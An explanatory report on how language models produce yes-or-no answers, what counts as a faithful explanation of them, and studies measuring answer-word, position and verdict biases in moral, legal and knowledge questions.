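# How language models choose yes-or-no answers and whether those choices can be explained

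## How a language model produces "yes" or "no", and what would count as an explanation

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it calculates the probability that each entry in a fixed vocabulary comes next, picks one entry, appends it and repeats the process. Companies have turned such programs into chat assistants, and people ask them yes-or-no questions, such as whether a news claim is true, whether an applicant should get a loan, or whether an article of a civil code covers a dispute. A one-word reply does not show how close the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were, or what made one higher than the other.

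Explainability research, which many authors call "interpretability", tries to present a model's behaviour in terms that people can understand. Yes-or-no answers are a convenient place to start because the arithmetic behind them is short enough to do by hand. Deciding what would count as an explanation of one is harder, and lawyers, engineers and ordinary users have wanted different things from an explanation.

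### From a question to a probability

The vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, give the example of "highest", which one common method of splitting text divides into "high" and "est". The model turns each token of the question into a list of numbers, transforms those lists many times over, and ends with one score for each entry in the vocabulary. A score, or logit, can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax converts scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

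P(token) = e^(score of token) / (sum of e^(score) over the whole vocabulary)

Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, because adding the same amount to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. The program then either picks the most likely token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). With sampling, the same question can get "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. They compute the answer word in the same way, but the text they are continuing then includes the reasoning.

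A language model's vocabulary has no single entry for "yes", so the probability of "yes" can't be read from one score. Typically, "yes", "Yes" and the same two forms with a leading space are four separate tokens, each with its own score, and "no" has another four. Which one the model produces depends on details of the prompt, the text that the model receives. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, examined LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Its prompt ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and after that marker the answer always came out capitalised and with a leading space. A script that compares the scores of the lower-case forms without a space therefore compares two tokens that the model never produced there. On one set of questions, such a script read 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers as "yes".

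The usual remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the forms of "yes", do the same for "no", and compare the totals. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) does this with "Acceptable", "Yes" and their lower-case forms on one side and their opposites on the other. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) combines scores with log-sum-exp, which is equivalent to summing the probabilities. Jayakumar and Thilak prefer to compare the highest-scoring form on each side, because greedy decoding outputs the single token with the highest score.

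Summing and taking the maximum can give different answers. Suppose two spellings of "yes" score 11.4 and 11.2, and the only likely spelling of "no" scores 11.5. Summing the probabilities of the two spellings gives "yes" the equivalent of a single score of 12.0, so "yes" wins. But each spelling scores lower than "no" individually, so the model prints "No". The sum better measures which answer has more probability overall, while the maximum better predicts what the model will print.

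### The log-odds, worked through

With the spellings pooled, one number describes the choice:

yes/no log-odds = log( P(yes) / P(no) )

The logarithm is the natural one. Positive values favour "yes", negative values favour "no", and zero is a tie. Both probabilities have the same softmax total underneath, so that total cancels, and the log-odds equal the score of "yes" minus the score of "no". To get back to a probability between the two answers alone, leaving every other token aside, one computes

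P(yes, of the two) = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

If a model gives "yes" a score of 12.0 and "no" a score of 11.0, the log-odds of "yes" are 1.0 and its probability is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Now suppose that the form of the prompt adds 1.5 in favour of "no", whatever the question, perhaps because "no" followed similarly worded prompts more often in the training text. The log-odds fall to −0.5 and the probability of "yes" to 38%, so greedy decoding outputs "no". The model has the same information about the question as before, but a reader who sees only the answer cannot tell this "no" from one based on the facts.

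A leaning of this kind, which does not depend on what the question asks, is called an answer prior. Response-form bias is a broader term for any change in the answer that comes from the answer word, the printed order of the options, a label or the role of the verdict, rather than from the question's content. Researchers have measured it with moral dilemmas, among other things.

Percentages can hide such a pull. At log-odds of 1.0, the pull of 1.5 lowers the probability of "yes" by 35 percentage points. At log-odds of 6.0, the same pull lowers it only from 99.8% to 98.9%, although the log-odds still fall by 1.5. *Rule vs. Consequence* uses the log-odds scale for this reason. In 59% of its test items, the probability of "acceptable" was below 10%, where even a sizeable shift in the scores hardly changes the percentage.

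The comparison also assumes that the two answers have most of the probability. If the most likely continuation is "It depends", the log-odds can still be calculated, but they compare two answers the model will probably not give. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to the words HIGH and LOW and checks this assumption. The different spellings of the two words together had at least 98% of the probability in every case.

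### Layers, activations and attention heads

The scores come from a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer consists of layers, blocks of calculation that run one after another. GPT-2, an early and small example, has 12 or more layers, depending on the version. Each layer takes the current list of numbers at each position in the text, computes a correction and adds it to the list. The final list is therefore the starting list plus the corrections from all the layers. Because the final scores depend almost linearly on this sum, researchers can estimate how much each layer's correction raised "yes" over "no", as Van Duijn and colleagues describe.

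Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer for a particular input, while its weights are set during training and stay the same for every input. For a yes-or-no answer, the activations at the last position before the answer matter most, because the model computes the scores directly from them. Researchers can record activations and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the answer from them. They can also overwrite activations during the calculation and see whether the answer changes. Overwriting gives stronger evidence because, as van Duijn and colleagues point out, a layer may contain information that the model never uses for its answer, so a successful probe doesn't show that the information had any effect.

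An attention head is a component of a layer that moves information between positions. For each position, it computes how well that position matches itself and every earlier one, converts the results into weights that add up to 1 (by softmax again), and brings in a mixture of their content in those proportions. Each layer has several heads working in parallel. When the model answers "Is the bridge in Lyon older than the one in Basel?", one head may draw heavily on "older" and another on the names of the cities. A heavy weight on a word does not prove that the word affected the answer, because the content at each position has already mixed with content from other positions in earlier layers. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, make this point about older networks that used attention, and it also applies to transformers.

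### What people want when they ask why

Most explanations of a language model's answers are post-hoc, meaning that someone produces them, usually after the decision, for a model that was not built to explain itself. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) contrasts them with intrinsic explanations, which come from models designed to be readable. Post-hoc methods can be applied to almost any model. Critics say they often give false explanations, but what "false" means depends on whether the person asking "why did it say yes?" wanted the cause of the answer, an account that sounds convincing, or reasons that would support the answer in law.

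Suppose a lease lets the landlord end it once the rent is thirty days late, and a tenant pays forty days late. The landlord's agent asks a model whether the landlord may end the lease. The model answers "yes", which is correct, and adds that tenants who fall this far behind rarely recover. But the answer stays "yes" if the agent changes forty days to ten, or to any other number, because prompts in this form bias the model towards "yes". That bias caused the original answer. The remark about tenants may well persuade the agent, who has seen such cases, but the model produced it only after giving the answer. The landlord is entitled to end the lease because of the clause and the date of payment, which played no part in the model's calculation.

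An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the answer, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to stop conflating the two. They worried that a judge shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend might mistake a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because if they already understood the model, they would not need one.

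An explanation that helps users make better decisions is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats this kind of benefit as a separate quality, called utility.

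To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers usually remove or alter whatever it names and see whether the answer changes, as the agent did with the number of days. How much this proves depends on the cases tried. A model that applied the clause and a model with a constant bias towards "yes" would give the same answer for every tenant who paid more than thirty days late, and only a case like the ten-day one would distinguish them. Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any method would prove faithful everywhere and proposed describing how faithful a method is for a given task or range of inputs. The question is still open. Sun describes explanations as simplified approximations of a model's inner workings, and in part of the thesis examines whether existing measures of faithfulness are reliable.

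Legal justification means reasons that support an answer from valid rules and the facts, whatever process produced the answer. For example, a judge who dislikes the defendant can still write a sound judgment. Legal theorists first distinguished between the process and the reasons for human judges. Silveira (2014), in *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions*, calls the way a judge reaches a decision "discovery" and the public defence of it "justification". Silveira cites the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick, for whom what prompts a judge to favour one side was "quite a different matter" from whether good reasons support that side.

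Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, applies the distinction to credit scoring. A technical explanation might state that an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection. Even if that explanation is perfectly faithful, it doesn't include a rule under which the lender may reject the applicant, and Górski argues that a right to explanation should cover the legal justification too. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) sets a stricter requirement, that systems retrieving legal texts be able to identify the official acts that put a given version of a rule in force on the date in question.

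*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) counts explanation as part of justification, and Silveira reports critics who think a rigid separation of the two is impossible or undesirable. The lease example shows that they have a point. Sound reasons support this particular "yes", but the same pull would also lead the model to approve evicting the tenant who paid ten days late. A justification supports only one answer, so whether to rely on the next one depends on what caused the first.

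### What a yes-or-no question can reveal

These questions are useful partly because the answer is a single token, whereas scoring a longer answer requires combining the probabilities of successive tokens, each of which depends on the tokens before it. "Yes" and "no" are also logical opposites, which allows a check that open questions lack. If the earlier question is reversed to ask whether the bridge in Basel is older than the one in Lyon, the correct answer must also reverse, unless the bridges are the same age. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) similarly uses pairs of prompts that differ only by a negating word, each with its own correct one-token answer.

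In principle, reversing the question also separates the contribution of the facts from the pull of the prompt's form. In the worked example, the facts contributed 1.0 towards "yes" and the form 1.5 towards "no", giving log-odds of −0.5. In the reversed question, the facts contribute 1.0 towards "no" and the form again contributes 1.5 towards "no", giving −2.5. The model prints "no" both times, so its answers contradict each other. The average of the two log-odds, −1.5, is the pull of the form, and half the difference between them, 1.0, is the contribution of the facts. This works only if the pull is the same in both wordings and reversal exactly flips the contribution of the facts. Neither is certain, since a new wording can bring pulls of its own.

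Having only two possible answers also makes weak performance look respectable. On a test with equal numbers of true and false statements, a coin scores 50% on average, and so does a program that always prints "yes". That program scores even higher, 0.67, on F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true statements that get a "yes". On short tests, luck can also raise the score. With 20 questions, a coin gets 14 or more right about one time in seventeen. A correct answer is also weak evidence of how the model chose it, since it rules out only one alternative. The model can reach the same "yes" by applying a rule correctly, recognizing a phrase that often occurs in true statements, having a bias that happens to favor the right answer, or guessing. A score well above 50% therefore shows that the model is doing something better than guessing, but not what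 it is doing.

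## Moral dilemmas asked in both directions: judgement, answer word and position

A contradiction between two answers is easier to detect than a wrong answer, because you can spot it without knowing which answer is right. Checking for contradictions is therefore useful for moral questions, on which people disagree. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave language models and people dilemmas in opposite wordings. Most of the models leaned towards "no" with either wording.

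404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the pattern with a dilemma in which your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. You can be asked either whether you would leave the call to help or whether you would stay on it rather than help. A person who answers "no" to both questions has rejected both options.

### The finding and the human comparison

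Cheung and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Newer models have since replaced all four. Dolan (2025) describes the four experiments in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. In the first, the models and 285 people from a representative US sample responded to 13 moral dilemmas and 9 collective-action problems, such as whether to save water in a drought. In the moral dilemmas, the models recommended inaction more often than people did, a tendency psychologists call omission bias.

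Omission bias can look like a tendency to answer "no", since answering "no" to "Do you quit your job?" also means doing nothing. Asking "Do you stay?" separates the two, because doing nothing then requires a "yes". The second experiment, with 474 new participants, used reworded but logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas, and the models showed both tendencies. The third used everyday conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", with 491 participants according to an earlier version of the paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024). For these conflicts, 404 Media reports an average gap between "yes" and "no" wordings of 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

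In the fourth experiment, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the bias. The version that Meta had fine-tuned as a chatbot leaned towards inaction and towards "no". The version with no fine-tuning did not, and neither did Centaur, a version that researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that chatbot training caused the bias, at least in this family of models, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the training did so. It also doesn't rule out other causes of a "no", such as missing knowledge or the behaviour of particular attention heads.

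### Three things in one word

The gap between wordings shows that something other than the dilemma affected the answer. Huang (2026) tried to identify it in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. Huang gave 20 dilemmas, 19 of them with the same story texts as Cheung and colleagues, to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Most models ran at more than one reasoning setting, giving 23 configurations. Huang sent 1,353,104 requests in total, each in a fresh conversation. Two dilemmas about a vet led some models to refuse, so the main results use only the other 18.

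The prompt "Do you approve of the act? Answer only with yes or no." lists "yes" first, so a model that answers "yes" has endorsed the act, used the word "yes" and picked the first option. If the question becomes "Do you oppose the act?", a model that still endorses the act has to answer "no", which is a different word and the second option. A model that answers "no" to both questions may be biased towards the word "no", towards the last option, or towards rejecting whatever the question proposes, and these two answers can't distinguish between the three biases.

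Huang's solution was to vary these factors independently, which experimenters call crossing. Each dilemma sets a course that breaks a moral rule for the greater good against one that keeps the rule. Huang calls the rule-breaking course the cost–benefit course and scores every answer by whether it favours that course. Two probabilities then describe a pair of opposite questions:

p₊ = probability of choosing the cost–benefit course when that takes a "yes"

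p₋ = probability of choosing the cost–benefit course when that takes a "no"

Their sum gives the stance and their difference gives the bias:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 (stance)

b = p₊ − p₋ (bias)

Suppose a model chooses the cost–benefit course 50% of the time when choosing it requires answering "yes", and 90% of the time when it requires answering "no". Its stance is 0.4, a moderate lean towards the course, and its bias is −0.4, a lean towards "no". A model that chooses the course with the same probability p in both wordings has a stance of 2p − 1 and no bias. A model that always answers "no" has a stance of 0 and a bias of −1.

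A model without bias gives an average of one "yes" per pair of questions, and a model with bias b gives an average of 1 + b. In the example, the average is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The calculation resembles the one for the two bridges, but uses probabilities instead of log-odds.

To separate the answer word from its place on the page, Huang also reversed the printed order. Write d(yes first) for the bias when the prompt lists "yes" before "no", and d(no first) for the bias in the other order. Then:

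position = ( d(yes first) − d(no first) ) / 2

word = ( d(yes first) + d(no first) ) / 2

The two terms add up to d(yes first), the result of the ordinary test. A bias towards the word "no" has the same sign in both orders, so it appears only in the sum, while a bias towards the last option changes sign when the order is reversed, so it appears only in the difference.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking switched off had the largest bias in the study:

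−0.91 = −0.70 (word) − 0.21 (position)

In the ordinary order, then, it gave about 0.09 "yes" answers per pair of questions, or "no" to both almost every time. The same two terms imply a bias of −0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49 when "no" comes first, which is about half a "yes" per pair. Changing the order would therefore help, but most of the pull came from the word. (Huang's decoder could not read all of this configuration's answers, so the figures rest on fewer complete sets than planned.)

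Answering "no" to both questions can be sincere, because a person can neither approve nor oppose. Huang concedes that forced answers cannot fully rule this out, but offers three pieces of evidence against it. First, models that could answer freely nearly always committed to one course. Second, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning were both close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas, yet their word terms were −0.70 and −0.03. Third, the pull toward "no" fell sharply when letters replaced "yes" and "no". The evidence from letters is the strongest, since a neutral respondent should still choose the letter that stands for "no" in both wordings. The evidence from free answers is weaker, because a model can decide what it would do without approving of it.

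### When letters replace the words

The word term is ambiguous because "yes" is both a word and the affirmative verdict. Reversing the printed order cannot separate the two, so Huang also used prompts that asked for "A" or "B", with "A" meaning yes in half of them and no in the other half. Combined with the two verbs and the two printed orders, this makes eight versions of each question. Any preference for the letter A or for the first option cancels across the eight. This leaves the stance and a tendency to affirm or reject whatever the question proposes, which Huang calls verdict attachment.

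Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' answers, and concluded that earlier claims about the models' moral judgements were untenable. Huang's design varies the labels so that their effect can be measured and removed.

All configurations in the table ran without reasoning. The first three columns of figures come from yes/no prompts and the last from prompts with letters.

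| Configuration | Ordinary test | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 (interval includes zero) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 (interval includes zero) |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 (interval includes zero) | −0.03 (interval includes zero) | −0.05 (by subtraction) | +0.42 |

An auditor who only reversed the question would rank Sonnet 4.5 worst of all the configurations and GPT-5.6-Luna among the best. When the models answered with letters, Sonnet 4.5 did not clearly lean towards either verdict, while Luna gave about 1.42 affirmative answers per pair of questions instead of 1. Sonnet 5 showed a milder form of Luna's pattern. Its verdict attachment was +0.26 and +0.32 in its two configurations, while its ordinary biases were only +0.07 and +0.12.

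Luna leans heavily towards affirming when labels stand in for "yes" and "no" (+0.42), but looks balanced when it uses the words themselves. The lean may carry over to yes/no prompts, in which case a pull of about −0.45 towards the word "no" must be cancelling it, since the word term there combines the two. Or the lean may arise only with labels. Huang takes the near-zero result to conceal the lean, and found it again with other pairs of labels, including 1/2 and +/−. It ranged from +0.16 to +0.42, and the interval excluded zero in all fifteen combinations of labels and reasoning settings. The lean is therefore not a peculiarity of the letter A, but these results don't show whether it is present when Luna answers with an ordinary "yes".

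A more serious qualification, from Huang's supplement, concerns the wording of the questions. In the main experiment, the two questions differ by one word, "approve" or "oppose". Cheung and colleagues mostly reworded the whole question so that each version named a different action, as in "Do you leave?" and "Do you stay?". When Huang rewrote the questions this way, Luna's verdict attachment shrank to between +0.07 and +0.13, with intervals that included zero. So the +0.42 describes how Luna answers questions with "approve" and "oppose", and does not establish a general habit of affirming.

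### Ratings and free answers as a check

If yes/no answers are unreliable, calling them biased requires some other measure of the model's view. Huang obtained one by asking for ratings of how acceptable each course was. The prompts used two scales (0 to 10 and 0 to 100), two directions for the scale and three wordings ("acceptable", "right" and "should"). Each applied once to the cost–benefit course and once to its alternative, which makes 24 versions per dilemma. With every rating rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the stance is

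θ = average acceptability of the cost–benefit course − average acceptability of the alternative

If the two courses of action have average ratings of 0.7 and 0.4, θ is 0.3. Ratings have their own biases, but these were much smaller than those in the yes/no format. On a scale from −1 to +1, estimates of θ from different versions of a question typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration, while the largest yes/no biases reached 0.9. In the median configuration, about 90% of the variation between versions came from the form of the question and 10% from randomness in sampling, so repeating one question many times would have removed little of the variation.

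The ratings also help to explain why a small bias can be misleading. Huang modelled the two probabilities as

p₊ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + m)/s)) and p₋ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − m)/s))

Here m is how far the form of the question shifts the answer, and s is how gradually the answer changes as the stance moves from one side to the other. If both are 0.2 and the model is evenly divided on a dilemma (θ = 0), the two probabilities are 73% and 27%, a bias of 0.46. If it clearly favours the cost–benefit course (θ = 0.8), they are 99% and 95%, a bias of 0.04. The form's effect, m, is the same in both cases, but it changes the probabilities less when the stance is strong, just as a shift of 1.5 barely changed the probability at log-odds of 6.0 in the earlier example.

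So a model can look unbiased because the test contained few hard cases for it. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning passed a demanding version of the test, since it was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and its estimated shift was still only −0.03. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three. Under Huang's model, its small average bias results from two large pulls in opposite directions, towards the word "no" and towards the option listed first, but this estimate is less secure because so few dilemmas were informative.

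As a further check, Huang let the models state their decisions in their own words and had two separate models from different families classify them. According to the classifiers, 97.5% of the 23,035 answers committed to a course of action. All 159 disagreements between the classifiers were about whether an answer had committed to a course, not which course it chose. Across dilemmas, the decisions correlated with the ratings at a median of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. The free-text decisions correlated equally well with stances calculated from the yes/no answers using the formula for z.

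This agreement is good evidence that the models have fairly stable leanings on these dilemmas, which a single yes/no question can measure wrongly. The leanings could still be biased, because all the measures used the same story texts and would all be affected by how a story was told. A correlation also reflects only the dilemmas' relative positions, so one format could still favour the cost–benefit course of action more than another across all the dilemmas.

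### What reasoning changed

At the low reasoning setting, Sonnet 5 wrote no reasoning on 99.1% of requests, Sonnet 4.6 on 96.5% and Luna on 60.5%. A comparison of "low reasoning" with "no reasoning" may therefore involve two sets of answers that were mostly given without reasoning.

Where models did reason at length, the largest biases shrank. Sonnet 4.5's ordinary bias moved towards zero by 0.70, Haiku 4.5's by 0.31 and Opus 5's by 0.28. The effect was uneven. In Sonnet 4.6, the maximum setting reduced the position term from −0.13 to −0.02 but did not detectably change the word term. GPT-5.4-mini went from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at the low setting and +0.11 at the high one, so it was most consistent when it didn't reason. Luna's ordinary bias hardly moved (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09), but its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then to +0.22, a change that the ordinary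 test alone would have missed.

The experiment used only 18 dilemmas, which limits how far its results generalise. More than a million requests make the averages precise for those dilemmas, but not for others, so Huang calculated the uncertainty intervals by resampling dilemmas. Huang didn't adjust the intervals for the number of comparisons, so a few of the smaller effects may be due to chance. The stories are also well known and may have been in the models' training data. Because moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, the experiment cannot show how often a bias makes a model wrong.

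### Questions with a correct answer

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, used questions that do have correct answers, all based on legal documents. One task was to decide whether a statement counts as hearsay, and another whether a contract clause is valid. Braun was looking for acquiescence bias, the tendency of people in surveys to agree with a statement whatever it says, which one estimate puts at around 10%. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, received 7,602 texts in English, German and Polish, each with five forms of question. For a contract clause these were in essence:

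- Is it valid or void?
- Is it valid?
- Do you agree that it is valid?
- Don't you agree that it is valid?
- Do you disagree that it is valid?

Braun found no general tendency to agree. In English, replacing a neutral choice between two options with a yes/no question about the first option made all five models reject it more often. Rejections rose by between 31% and 203%. GPT-4o's rose from 1,265 to 2,145 out of 3,394. In German and Polish, the form of the question also changed the answers, but in no consistent direction.

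The effect of a shift towards "no" on accuracy depended on the errors a model was already making. Llama 3.3 70B rarely accepted an option wrongly in one task about non-compete clauses, so the shift made it less accurate. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model often accepted options wrongly in a task about confidentiality, and the same shift made it more accurate.

Braun concludes that the models are biased towards the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement. The evidence is the last form of question, "Do you disagree?", in which "no" means accepting the first option. Four of the five models answered "no" to it more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral question. However, those answers should be compared with neutral choices of the first option, and on that comparison the count fell in all five models, from 2,129 to 1,476 for GPT-4o. Braun's English counts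 therefore fit a tendency to reject the first option better than they fit a bias towards a word. That tendency would produce "no" to "Do you agree?" and "yes" to "Do you disagree?".

Across the "agree" and "disagree" questions in English, GPT-4o gave 1,417 and 1,918 "yes" answers out of 3,394 each, or 0.98 per pair, which is a bias of −0.02 by Huang's formula. The other four models gave between 1.20 and 1.30 per pair, a lean towards "yes". A shift away from the neutral question is therefore separate from a contradiction between opposite questions, and the same answers can show a good deal of one and little of the other. Braun tried only one prompt for each form and listed "Yes" before "No", so the data cannot separate the effect of the answer word from that of its position.

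### Six languages and the negative question

In *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (October 2026), Huang, Lu and Cai returned to moral questions with newer models and more languages. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French, using questions about up to 105 short stories. Of these stories, 85 came from a published set with people's ratings of how wrong each act was. They asked every question with opposite terms, for example "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Was what Finn did right?"

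On plain questions, all 48 combinations of model and language leaned towards "no", averaging −0.11. Huang and colleagues halve the difference between the two wordings, so this figure is not directly comparable with those in the table above. On the scale used for Sonnet 4.5, it is −0.22, or about 0.78 "yes" answers per pair. Their German result and Braun's look inconsistent but could both be right, because Braun measured changes from a neutral question, used contract clauses and tested older models.

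When the models instead chose a letter standing for a full statement, such as "I support what Elsa did", they leaned towards the statement that repeated the question's term, by +0.08 on average. A model could lean towards "no" in one format and towards the proposed term in another, somewhat as Luna did. Huang and colleagues describe this as an echo of the question's wording, which is a simpler explanation than a preference for affirming. But it cannot fully explain Luna's result, because the letters in that test stood only for "yes" and "no".

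These habits left the pattern of moral judgements largely intact. The researchers listed each model's scores on every story in each language and called this list a judgement profile. Profiles from free sentences, lettered statements and plain yes/no questions typically correlated at 0.90 or more. A model's profile also resembled its own profile in another language (0.88 on average) more than another model's profile in the same language (0.81).

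Negative questions were the exception. If someone asks "Do you not agree with what she did?", "yes" can mean "yes, I agree" or "yes, you're right, I don't". Conventions differ between languages and within them. Huang and colleagues had the models begin a sentence with "yes" or "no", then compared that word with the meaning of the sentence, taking "yes" to affirm the term in the question, such as "agree". The two conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. In English, models nearly always used "yes" to affirm the term after "Don't you think?" (99%), but seldom after "Do you not agree?" or "Do you not oppose?" (22%).

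The sentences hardly changed. Their profiles correlated at 0.94 with those from free sentences, but at only 0.67 with those from their own opening words. Much of the apparent change in judgement after a negative question is therefore a scoring error, and Braun had treated the "Don't you agree?" form as ambiguous for the same reason. The comparison relies on a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, to interpret the sentences, and Sonnet 5 was also one of the eight models tested. Native readers agreed with its interpretations on 95.5% of 400 replies in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, but nobody checked the Korean and French replies by hand.

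## Answering "no" when knowledge is missing

The comparison of Llama 3.1 versions suggested that chatbot training contributes to the tendency to answer "no", but it did not show what happens inside a model when it gives that answer. Researchers at Seoul National University have proposed two causes. Certain attention heads may give too much weight to the word "No" in the instructions, and models may default to "no" when they lack the knowledge to answer. The evidence for the second cause is stronger.

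### Attention on the word "No"

Yu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, turned ordinary questions into yes/no questions by adding a proposed answer. For example, "What is 1+1?" becomes "What is 1+1? Is the answer 2?" If the proposed answer is wrong, the correct reply is "no". They tested GPT-4 and four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. On most of the tests, the models' "yes" answers were more reliable than their "no" answers, because the models rejected many correct proposed answers. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, 85% of Mistral's "yes" answers were right, but it accepted only 42% of the correct proposed answers.

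Each prompt began with an instruction to answer Yes or No, so both words were in the text the model received. Yu and colleagues reasoned that a head which draws more on "No" than on "Yes" pushes the answer towards "no". For one head and one question, they defined the negative attention score as

score = sum over positions of (a_No + a_Yes) × log(a_No / a_Yes)

Here a_No and a_Yes are the attention weights that a position gives to the words "No" and "Yes" in the instruction, and the sum covers the positions that follow the instruction. The term in the first brackets is large only if the head attends to these words. The logarithm is positive if "No" gets more weight than "Yes".

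Suppose a head gives "No" a weight of 0.30 and "Yes" a weight of 0.10 at one position. That position adds 0.40 × log 3, or about 0.44, to the head's score. With weights of 0.03 and 0.01, the ratio is the same but the contribution is only 0.04, since the head is mostly attending to something else. Swapping the original weights gives −0.44. If the head contributes 0.44 at each of 50 positions, its score is about 22, so a longer question produces a larger score even if the head's preference is no stronger. Adding the scores of all the heads gives a score for the whole model.

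Across 1,500 questions, the correlation between the whole-model score and the model's confidence in "no" ranged from 0.36 to 0.63, depending on the model. For LLaMA, however, the correlation was no longer statistically significant after controlling for confidence in "yes". The highest-scoring heads were largely the same for general knowledge, mathematics and logic, with an overlap of 74% to 80% among the top 100. This suggests that these heads attend to "No" regardless of the question.

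To correct the bias, Yu and colleagues retrained up to 30 of these heads in each model. They took open-ended questions that the model answered correctly and turned them into yes/no questions whose correct answer was "yes", so a "no" was unlikely to reflect missing knowledge. They then trained the heads one at a time to produce "yes" on the questions that had received a "no", changing only the weights that determine where a head attends. They cancelled any change that raised the attention score, and stopped once the whole-model score fell below the lowest value for a question the model had already answered correctly.

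The table shows results for two models before and after this tuning. GSM8K is a set of math word problems. "Yes" was correct for half the questions in each test, so the last column can be calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Correct proposals accepted | Share of answers that were "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MuSiQue | 65% → 71% | 42% → 59% | 25% → 37% |
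| LLaMA, MuSiQue | 72% → 76% | 56% → 68% | 32% → 42% |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 50% → 51% | 16% → 78% | 16% → 77% |
| LLaMA, GSM8K | 54% → 55% | 34% → 84% | 29% → 79% |

On MuSiQue, the tuning made both models more accurate. On GSM8K, it replaced a bias towards "no" with an equally strong bias towards "yes", and accuracy stayed close to chance. Yu and colleagues count the higher F1 scores as an improvement, but Mistral's score rose from 0.25 to 0.62, which is still below the 0.67 it would get by always answering "yes".

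### Sorting questions by what the model knows

Only some wrong "no" answers come from missing knowledge. When Yu and colleagues took the MuSiQue questions that LLaMA had wrongly answered "no" and asked them again in open-ended form, the model answered about 39% correctly, called about 21% unanswerable and got the rest wrong. Three of the same researchers then examined the two cases separately in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025). They sorted questions by the model's parametric knowledge, which is stored in its weights during training, as opposed to information in the prompt.

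Song and colleagues used seven question sets and four models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o. For questions that already had a yes/no form, the model chose between a statement, its negation and "I don't know". They shuffled the options three times and kept only the questions for which the model's choice stayed the same. For other questions, the model gave a short answer or replied "Unanswerable". In both cases it could reason first but received no supporting text. They then had three groups of questions for each model, based on whether its knowledge was correct, wrong or missing.

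They then asked each question in two forms. One demanded "yes" or "no", and the other offered two full statements to choose from, so that the model could reject a claim without producing the word "no". For each form they calculated

Δ = accuracy when "no" is correct − accuracy when "yes" is correct

A model that always answers "no" has a Δ of 1, and one that always answers "yes" has a Δ of −1. The negative bias score is half the difference between the two forms:

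negative bias score = ( Δ(yes/no form) − Δ(statement form) ) / 2

When Qwen lacked the relevant knowledge, its average Δ was 0.83 in the yes/no form and 0.26 in the statement form, which gives a score of 0.28. The scores below are calculated from the same averages over the seven question sets.

| Model | Correct knowledge | Wrong knowledge | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
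| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

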